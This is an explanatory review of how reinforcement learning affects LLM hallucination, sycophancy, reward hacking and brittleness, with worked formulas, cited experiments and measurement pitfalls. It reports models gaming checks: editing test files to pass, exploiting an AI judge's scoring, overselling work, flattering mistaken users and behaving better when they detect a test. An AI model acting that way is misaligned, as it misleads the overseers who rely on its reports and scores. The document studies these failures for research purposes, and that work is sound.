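Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It measures drift, and β sets the price of drifting. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

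β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is fixed. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible result. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.6 while corrections score 0.5. With β at 0.1, the multipliers are e⁶ and e⁵, so agreement gains on correction by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The new agreement rate is

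0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) ≈ 64%

The result depends heavily on β, and swapping the two scores reverses the direction:

| β | Agreement rate if agreeing scores 0.1 more | Agreement rate if agreeing scores 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.4% |

The final rate also depends on how often the model agreed with mistaken users before training. A model that starts at 1% reaches about 3% at β = 0.1 and about 60% at β = 0.02, while one that never agreed stays at zero.

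Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative probability, so a failure that the reward does not measure spreads only if it is more common among answers that score well for some other reason. For example, if flattering answers tend to be longer and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, RL will increase flattery even though flattery itself does not affect the score.

### The theorem on sycophancy

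Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this formula to prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that training changes the agreement rate on a prompt by exactly

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity used here.) When the penalty is strong, so that training changes the model only a little, this is close to Cov(A, r)/β. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. In the worked case the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, and dividing by β gives a rise of 24 percentage points, almost the same as the exact figure.

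Under a weaker penalty, predictions based on average reward can get the direction of change wrong. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining corrections are excellent and score 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. At β = 2, agreement rises from 40% to about 45%, as expected from the averages. At β = 0.5, the exponential gives so much weight to the few excellent corrections that agreement falls to about 11%. Rare, high-scoring flattery can instead increase agreement. Correlation with reward therefore determines only the initial direction of change.

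Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who compare answers. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. A gap of 0.1 means they choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. That bias would be hard to notice in the data, but in the worked case it is enough to raise agreement from 40% to 64%.

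However, a majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth endorses something dangerous and they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative, because fitting the reward model to these preferences gives the rare dangerous answers very low scores.

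Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, since that person's misconception then affects the choice. Developers could test this by having someone else compare the answers.

The theorems describe an idealised form of RLHF with unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that finds the exact optimum for each prompt. Real models have limited capacity, and what they learn on one prompt affects others. If the reward model cannot reproduce the raters' choices, a bias towards agreement still guarantees a positive gap when the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors. When the bias is small, the gap can be negative.

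The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and corrections. In the worked case m₁/m₀ is e, so λ is 0.1. The penalty cancels the gap and agreement stays at 40%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one keeps the model closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced. It does not reduce the sycophancy that the model already had.

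Applying the penalty requires knowing which users are wrong and detecting when an answer endorses their belief. An answer can endorse a belief implicitly, for instance through the facts it includes, and a model may learn to exploit errors in the detector. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy, but that experiment used the corrected reward to choose among finished answers, not to train a model.

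### Whether real rewards favour agreement

The theorem shows what happens if agreement correlates with reward, but not how often it does. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt that supported the user's mistaken suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

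Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on that share, the size of each gap, and how often the model already agrees. The answers are also an imperfect guide to the correlation in the theorem, because the experimenters told the model to agree with the user or to correct them. Instructions to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more assertive style, which reward models may score higher regardless of content. Some prompts contained no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

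Shapira and colleagues next sampled several answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from larger samples increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. The theory predicts both changes, but this was a fairly easy test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. An RLHF version of the model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, though this result comes from a single pair of models.

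Byrnes and Schulman disagree about which rewards developers can build, and the formula is consistent with both positions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give some grounds for optimism about measurable failures. They had AI systems devise training methods and data to counter ten alignment failures, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Post-training of this kind need not involve RL, but the result shows that later training can reduce a failure once developers can measure it. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody is measuring.

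### Predictions for the four failures

This view predicts that hallucination will persist or increase wherever the scorer cannot detect false answers and inventing them improves the score. Confident false claims should survive in long answers that raters have no time to check, and in reasoning that happens to reach the right result. On short questions with a reliable answer key and a penalty for errors, this view predicts, as Schulman does, that hallucination should fall.

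RLHF should increase sycophancy where agreement scores higher than correction and reduce it where agreement scores lower. Developers can test this by measuring the score gap on the model's own answers before training, then checking whether sycophancy changed as predicted. If sycophancy rose under light training even though corrections had scored higher on average, that would be evidence against the theorem as a description of real training. RLVR does not reward pleasing the user, so it should not increase sycophancy unless agreement happens to correlate with passing the check.

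Reward hacking should increase with more RL against the same flawed scorer, provided the model sometimes hacks and hacking scores higher on average than honest work. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass 20% of the time and hacked attempts pass 50%. Hacking then correlates with reward, even though a hacked pass scores the same as an honest one. On an easy problem, honest attempts nearly always pass, so hacking has little advantage for RL to reinforce. Hacking should therefore grow fastest on the hardest tasks. On Byrnes's account, the form of hacking should also depend on the grader, with models tampering when the checks are automatic and overselling their work when the judge is an AI.

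The view predicts least about brittleness in general. If the reward never covers a particular rewording, RL does not directly improve or worsen the model's response to it. The view makes a clearer prediction about grading cues. If a model has learned different habits for different graders, adding a line about a test script to an otherwise identical request should change its behavior, and rewording that leaves those cues intact should matter much less.

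## The view that the causes lie in pre-training, out of reinforcement learning's reach

Schulman and Byrnes both explain failures by what developers reward. Other researchers put less weight on the reward because they think the causes are in place before RL begins. People often conflate two arguments for this view. Yann LeCun argues that any model that writes one token at a time will make errors that no training can remove. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL mostly changes how often a model does things it can already do. Their argument depends on experiments, and it leaves RL considerable power over bad habits.

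### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

Sutskever expected human feedback to end hallucination. LeCun thought that the architecture itself had to change, according to Turing Post's *Large language models are making things up*, and supported this with a short calculation. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If these errors are independent and nothing later can repair them, an answer of n tokens is sound with probability

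(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, the probability is about 37% at n = 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. Training can lower e, but this only postpones the decline. If e falls to 0.0001, the probability reaches 37% at 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The trade news site PPC Land quotes LeCun as concluding that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Suppose a model misreads one question in ten and gets 1% of the tokens in that answer wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is 0.001 per token, yet 90% of its 1,000-token answers have no errors.

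Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests an alternative in which an answer that has gone off track has a chance r of recovering at each step. If e is the chance of going off track at each step, the probability that a long answer is on track when it ends settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this is about 91%, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. Being on track at the end is enough when a model reasons in writing first and can withdraw a mistake before giving its final answer. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems but reports no results.

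Models trained with RL do catch some of their own mistakes, as R1 did when it spelled out DEEPSEEK to count the Ds. But Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's answers, often copied the form of self-correction without dropping the wrong hypothesis.

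An external checker makes recovery far more likely. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, it has practically no chance of writing a correct proof. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets ten independent tries at each, its chance of completing all 1,000 is above 99.9999%.

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of an irreparable error, LeCun's formula would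 have given the whole proof about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct.

The proof was longer than it needed to be, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge admitting to having lengthened it for fun. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that it also took months of expert human guidance. Even so, the proof met the requirement that every line be correct. The formula therefore does not describe a model working with a checker.

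### What survives of the argument

A model can only recover from errors that it or a checker can detect. If it invents a birthday in a biography, nothing it writes afterwards is likely to expose the mistake, so r is close to zero and LeCun's formula is roughly right. A biography with 20 such details, each 95% likely to be correct, has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

How quickly errors build up also depends on the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. Writing token by token lowers the ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how strongly the output's tokens are correlated.

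LeCun also made an argument to Fridman that does not depend on the formula. He said fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and someone can break the model by finding a prompt unlike those used in training. A model that can write long proofs could still be brittle in this way.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

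Yue and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLVR can solve problems that their base models cannot. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on k. For example, a base model with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If, after RL, it solves eight of the problems 90% of the time and the other two never, its pass@1 rises to 72% but its pass@256 falls to 80%. The trained model is much more useful, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

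Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. A distilled model, however, stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger model seems to have added something that RL did not.

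One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on this measure RL helped at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school-level problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The sample is small, but luck is unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program rarely passes all its tests by accident.

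In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to SFT. They trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints from its pre-training. Applying RL directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level maths. When SFT came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because the maths models that Yue and colleagues studied also went straight from pre-training to RL, and their range still narrowed. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal the narrowing.

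Others think the RL runs were too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL project found that a model trained with prolonged RL solved problems that its base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports no sign of this from more standard training. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, though it had not tried ProRL's method.

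The most informative reply comes from testing what a model can do before reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each.

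RL left two of the models at zero. The third rose to 48%. According to its training logs, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before RL. Qu also gave the models 100 examples of combined operations before RL. With these examples, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had stayed at zero, solved 6% of the test problems on a single attempt before RL and 45% after it. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%.

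So RL can turn a combination that a model almost never produces into one it produces often, if some attempt succeeds first. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since "never" always means never within some number of attempts. Both sides accept that a model can learn little from RL when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such problems need some outside structure before a model can learn from rewards.

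### Forgotten facts and missing facts

The same limit applies to facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without written reasoning and rewarded only correct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the RL training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 30% to 46%.

The gains depended on how often the model had produced the right answer before RL. The researchers sampled 128 answers from the pre-RL model to each question it had got wrong. RL fixed only 6–13% of the errors where the right answer had never appeared, about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% where it had appeared at least 65 times. RL brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a hard benchmark on which the models scored around 4–5% before RL.

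Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that RL improves access to stored facts. They trained a model on facts that seemed absent from its pre-training text, then tested it on different facts that were common in such text but it had failed to recall. RL raised accuracy on these from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% for SFT on the same data. The training facts did not contain the test answers, so the model must have already stored those answers.

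If the model never learned a fact, RL can reinforce the right answer only when the model happens to guess it. If the model guesses a stranger's birthday at random, a group of eight rollouts has about a 2% chance of including the right date. When one does, RL reinforces that date and the model starts to learn that one birthday. A lucky guess is practically impossible for the title of an obscure film. RL can still make the model guess less often if abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. It can also teach the model to use a search tool and get the fact from the results.

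The limit on what RL can add therefore doesn't prevent it from suppressing a habit. A model that flatters mistaken users half the time already corrects them the rest of the time, so RL only has to make the corrections more common. RL may still be able to remove a failure that began in pre-training.

### What this view predicts

If RL mostly re-weights existing behaviour, a failure seen after RL should be measurable before it, though developers may need thousands of samples to find a rare one. But almost any failure might turn up in a large enough sample, so its presence before RL is weak support for this view. A better test is whether models that fail more often before RL also fail more often after the same training. Bansal and colleagues found a similar relationship for success, where checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

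If this view is right, RL will correct hallucinations about facts the model can sometimes recall. When the model lacks the fact, it should keep giving false answers unless it learns to abstain or look things up. A model that could reliably answer questions, without tools, about facts absent from all its training data would be strong evidence against the view.

If this view is right, base models should already be sycophantic, which they are to some degree, and prompts that make a base model agree with the user should tend to do the same after RL. The view would be hard to defend if a base model never gave in to mistaken users over thousands of attempts but its RL-trained version regularly did.

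Reward hacks that spread during RL should appear occasionally in samples from the starting model. But Qu's experiment suggests that a model may know how to find a test file and how to edit one without ever having combined the two to pass a test. One accidental success during training could be enough for RL to make the combination common, so a developer who samples too few attempts beforehand would wrongly conclude that the hack was new.

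If this view is right, RL should leave most of a model's brittleness in place. Prompt rewordings that cause errors in the base model should still cause them after RL, except where the training prompts included similar variations.

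## Where the three views disagree and how their predictions are tested

Suppose a company adds a penalty for wrong answers to its RL training, and its model stops making up people's birthdays. Schulman's argument predicts this. Byrnes's does too, because a program can check a birthday, and so does the pre-training view if the model sometimes said "I don't know" beforehand. The result therefore does little to settle which view is right. The three views make different predictions only in some cases, and four questions about a failure help to identify those cases.

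### Four questions

The pre-training view holds only if nearly every failure is present before RL. Byrnes, in *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, argues that a recognisable bad habit is too unlikely to arise by chance, so some stage of training must have produced it, though not always the first. Finding the habit before RL does not show what RL will do to it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 501 billion parameters, describes the SFT checkpoint as a good guide to which behaviours a model has, although how common they are could still change dramatically during RL.

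Schulman's remedy depends on the reward being lower for failures than for successes, and Byrnes doubts that this holds for much of what people want from a model. Developers can check before training by scoring examples of both.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how much RL depends on the model already sampling the better behaviour, using tiny models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In the puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. When the pre-training games included the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they included it in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made the switch even rarer.

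The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win. A run with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance of learning the switch, compared with 10% for 10 groups and 90% for 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, so a behaviour that RL seems unable to teach may only need more training. The threshold of 35 depends on the learning rate and model size, so it doesn't transfer directly to large models. Reflection AI's model rarely abstained, so the team added SFT examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions, before starting RL. This avoided waiting for RL to reinforce abstention from rare rollouts.

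Developers train models on a curated set of tasks and expect repairs to carry over to quite different ones. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a way to build RL-trained models in which repairs do not carry over. A repair did carry over in the puzzle experiments. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. But all the puzzles had the same form, so the habit only had to transfer between similar situations.

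The three views answer these questions differently for each failure:

| Failure | RL can remove it | RL creates what its reward cannot see | The causes lie in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Falls if a wrong answer scores below "I don't know"; persists if they score the same | Falls on short, checkable questions; persists or grows in long answers that nobody can check | Falls for facts the model can sometimes recall; persists for missing facts unless the model learns to abstain or search |
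| Sycophancy | Falls if an answer key sets the score and users in training push back | Rises where agreement outscores correction, and falls where it doesn't | Already present in the base model, and the same prompts trigger it after RL |
| Reward hacking | A particular hack disappears once developers correct the score | Grows with more RL against the same flawed scorer, fastest on hard tasks | Any hack that spreads already appears, if rarely, in the starting model's samples |
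| Brittleness | Falls for the kinds of variation included in training | Changes little, except that cues about the grader alter behaviour | Persists outside the kinds of variation included in training |

The three views' predictions differ least in the brittleness row. They differ more on long answers that nobody can check and on hacks with no apparent cause.

### Comparing checkpoints, siblings and rewards

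The most direct test is to give the same questions to successive checkpoints of one open model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports such a comparison on 100 software tasks, each attempted three times before RL and three times after. Tool errors rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt, partly because the later model used its tools more. But an AI judge compared 30 pairs of attempts and preferred the later model's attempt in 25 of them.

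An average over many questions can hide a failure. If 90 answers improve by 0.2 points and 10 get worse by 1 point, the average still rises. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares answers to the same prompt across checkpoints and counts reward hacking whenever the reward model's score rises while an outside judge's score falls. In 3 of 12 settings, this comparison found reward hacking that did not appear in the averages. But any drop in the judge's score counted, so noise in those scores can inflate the total.

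Comparing checkpoints shows when a change happened but not why, because an RL stage introduces new prompts, longer answers and more training as well as a reward, and any of these could be the cause.

To get closer to the cause of a failure, researchers train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with RL and one without, and compare these sibling models. Bansal and colleagues did this with RL and SFT, and also compared the siblings on six benchmarks outside maths, where side effects might appear. Researchers could also vary the amount of RL to test Byrnes's rule of thumb that more of a training component brings more of its characteristic failure.

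One pair of sibling models is rarely enough to test for an effect of RL. In the puzzle experiments, each run learned either nearly all the rules or nearly none, and identical settings could produce both outcomes. If a run has an even chance of learning something, two runs with identical settings will differ half the time. A researcher with only one run of each kind could mistake this chance difference for one caused by RL.

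To test whether the scorer is responsible, researchers can change only the reward and keep the starting model, the prompts and the amount of training fixed. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of a small model on 20 automatic rewards, such as readability and formality. The models' behaviour changed along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Different rewards can therefore have overlapping effects, so a side effect that follows training on one reward may not be specific to it. Rewards also differ in how fast they change a model, so a fair comparison uses models that have drifted equally far from the starting model.

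### Untrained controls and company releases

Researchers can also test the effect of training within a single model by training it on some items and holding out similar ones as controls. If the model improves on both, a general change may explain it. If it improves only on the trained items, it has probably learned little beyond those items.

Training can spill over onto the control problems, which weakens the comparison. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that rewarding a hack on one programming problem made hacks more likely on others. Suppose hacking rises from 2% to 50% on the trained problems and from 2% to 40% on the controls. After training, the two sets differ by 10 percentage points, but training raised hacking by 48 points on the trained problems and could be responsible for the entire 38-point rise on the controls. A sibling model that didn't get this training would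 show how much of the rise is spillover.

Comparing a company's successive releases covers the models that people use. But the company may also change the pre-training text, model size, instructions, tools and safety training between releases, so a fall in hallucination from one release to the next is weak evidence about the effect of RL.

Published reports also omit measurements needed for the comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration, although GPT-4's report had. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports whether RL still damages calibration as it did in GPT-4.

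### Forecasting what reinforcement learning will do

A forecast made before training is a demanding test, because nobody can fit the explanation to the result afterwards. The covariance that Shapira and colleagues derived gives a direction for sycophancy but not a speed. Reflection AI's equation adds the speed. Let π be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, and let g be its reward advantage, measured in standard deviations within a group. Then, for each unit of training,

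change in log(π/(1 − π)) ≈ c · g · π(1 − π)

where c is a constant for the training recipe. The sign of g gives the direction, and the speed also depends on how common the behaviour already is. At π = 50% the last factor is 0.25, and at 1% it is about 0.01, so the log-odds of the rarer behaviour move about 25 times more slowly.

Reflection AI fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the starting model's pass@k. Those figures cover only gains the developers wanted. For misbehaviour, the company reports that it used the equation to predict correctly whether a habit would grow or shrink under different rewards, and that it used such forecasts to suppress needless formatting and template-like answers.

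These habits are common, so they are easy to measure. The forecasts started from a few dozen groups of rollouts. With 40 groups of 16, for example, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand rollouts would have about a 50% chance of not appearing.

Deng and colleagues forecast the step at which at least half of a model's rollouts would be hacks. The starting rate of hacking was not enough to predict this step, because a model that hacked more at first could take longer to reach it. Their simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly draws simulated rollouts and updates the probabilities, letting a hack on one problem affect the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight unseen training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

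Forecasts of the median onset were typically off by 11.3%, and the predicted ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, probably because onset varies so much that five runs are a small sample. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to help choose the order of the training problems. In real training, hacking began after nearly twice as many steps with the chosen orders as with ordinary ones.

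This is the best forecast of an RL side effect so far, but forecasting was easier because the reference runs came from the same pool of problems, the loopholes were known, and a detector for the hacks already existed. The simulator predicts when a familiar hack will take over but cannot identify a hack that nobody has thought to look for.

Hamidieh and colleagues forecast the whole model that a new reward would produce by combining models already trained on other rewards. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, training for brevity raises this to 20%, and training for formality lowers it to 5%. For a reward that adds the two, the forecast is 10% × (20/10) × (5/10) = 10%, before rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 100%. When the new reward was a mixture of old ones, the combined model recovered most of the gain from real RL, often with errors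 no larger than the difference between two RL runs. For other rewards, researchers can compute a score in advance to judge how far to trust the forecast.

Forecasts do worse without such help. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the best language model scored only 0.43 at predicting reward curves during RL. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.13, and neither approach reliably predicted which runs would fail. Abahana built a warning system that used measurements from one checkpoint to predict hacking by the next. It caught 79% of the cases, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. It may do worse on a new run, since its training and test data came from the same prompts and runs.

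Rare failures are even harder to predict. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), forecasts based on ordinary samples underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested on toxic prompts from real users.

Work on supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, though it isn't direct evidence about RL. In one test, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that fine-tuning would increase a hidden behaviour but badly underestimated the size of the effect. It predicted that the behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, and it appeared in 63.4%. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to pick out a behaviour that a set of training examples would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time.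 The task was hard by design, because Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects. But they also cite an accidental case, in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

Take two invented models and 100 factual questions. Model X gets 60 right, gets 34 wrong and abstains on 6. Model Y gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 50. Which one hallucinates more depends on the denominator:

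| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 30% | X |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 34% | 20% | Y |
| Wrong answers among attempted questions | 36% | 40% | X |
| Wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions | 85% | 29% | Y |
| Total score, wrong answers cost 1 point | +26 | +10 | X |
| Total score, wrong answers cost 3 points | −42 | −30 | Y |

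If Y were X after a round of RL, a company could correctly report that false answers had fallen from 34% to 20% of questions. A critic could also be correct in replying that the model's answers had become less reliable, because the share of its answers that were wrong had risen from 36% to 40%. Under the scoring rule, Y does better than X once the penalty for an error exceeds about 2.1 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 68%.

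Reflection AI uses the measure in the fourth row, wrong answers as a share of everything the model did not get right. It shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it can rise while a model improves. If further training brought X to 80 right answers, 18 wrong answers and 2 abstentions, its wrong answers would fall by almost half, but its "hallucination rate" would rise from 85% to 90%. Readers can calculate whichever rate they need if a report gives all three counts.

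A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time.

Sycophancy tests have the same problem with denominators. Before RL, a model might give 40 right answers and abandon 10 of them when users object. After RL, it might give 80 and abandon 16. The share it abandons would fall from 25% to 20%, but the number would rise from 10 to 16.

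### Other traps

A test built from an older model's failures exaggerates how much any later model has improved. If two models each have a 70% chance of getting any question right, and a tester gives the newer one only the questions the older one got wrong, the newer one will get 70% of them right and look far better. The tester should also retest the older model on those questions, because it would get 70% right on a second try.

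Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can make a failure mode seem fixed when the model has only memorised the answers. If the questions were in the pre-training text, the checkpoints before and after RL were both trained on them, so a comparison between the two may still be valid. Questions that leak into the RL prompts distort the comparison more, because they help only the later checkpoint.

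A model can learn to exploit an AI judge's errors. Reflection AI first based its rewards on five kinds of answer, from confidently right to confidently wrong, and its judge inferred confidence from the wording. The model learned to exploit this, so the team tightened the judge's instructions and reduced the categories to right, wrong and abstained. If the same judge had also scored the final results, the exploit would have looked like progress. A second judge helps, but judges can disagree about whether anything improved. In Abahana's most aggressive RL setting, two AI judges' scores moved in opposite directions on about 9% of the matched answers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

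Finally, the most tightly controlled experiments use the smallest models. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters, Abahana's were about the size of GPT-2, and Deng and colleagues' largest had 4 billion. A standard puzzle run also contained only about 100,000 rollouts, while Reflection AI's RL training produced more than 100 million, so a rare behaviour had about a thousand times as many chances to appear there.

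## Hallucination: what happens when the reward does or does not pay for "I don't know"

RLVR usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and none of the three views predicts that such a reward will stop a model from guessing. Researchers have trained models with this reward and with rewards that score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and the rates of false answers differ widely. The models in these experiments have roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

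### Confident errors in Tülu 3

A wrong answer does less damage if the model gave it a low probability, because software can then withhold the answer or look the fact up. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, therefore counted confident errors separately. They asked each model 22,267 short factual questions and marked an answer right if it matched any recorded name for the correct person, place or thing. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens was at least 0.95. For example, a wrong three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 would count, because their geometric mean is 0.956.

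The developers of Tülu 3 released a checkpoint after every stage of training. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all questions, and the last follows from them:

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
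| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The base model was wrong on about 4% of the answers it gave with at least 95% confidence, as expected of a well-calibrated model. After RLVR, 13% of such answers were wrong. Confident errors rose more during DPO (1.63 percentage points) than during RLVR (1.04), but confident correct answers also rose far more during DPO. Wrong answers made up 24% of the net increase in confident answers during RLVR, compared with 17% during DPO and 12% during SFT.

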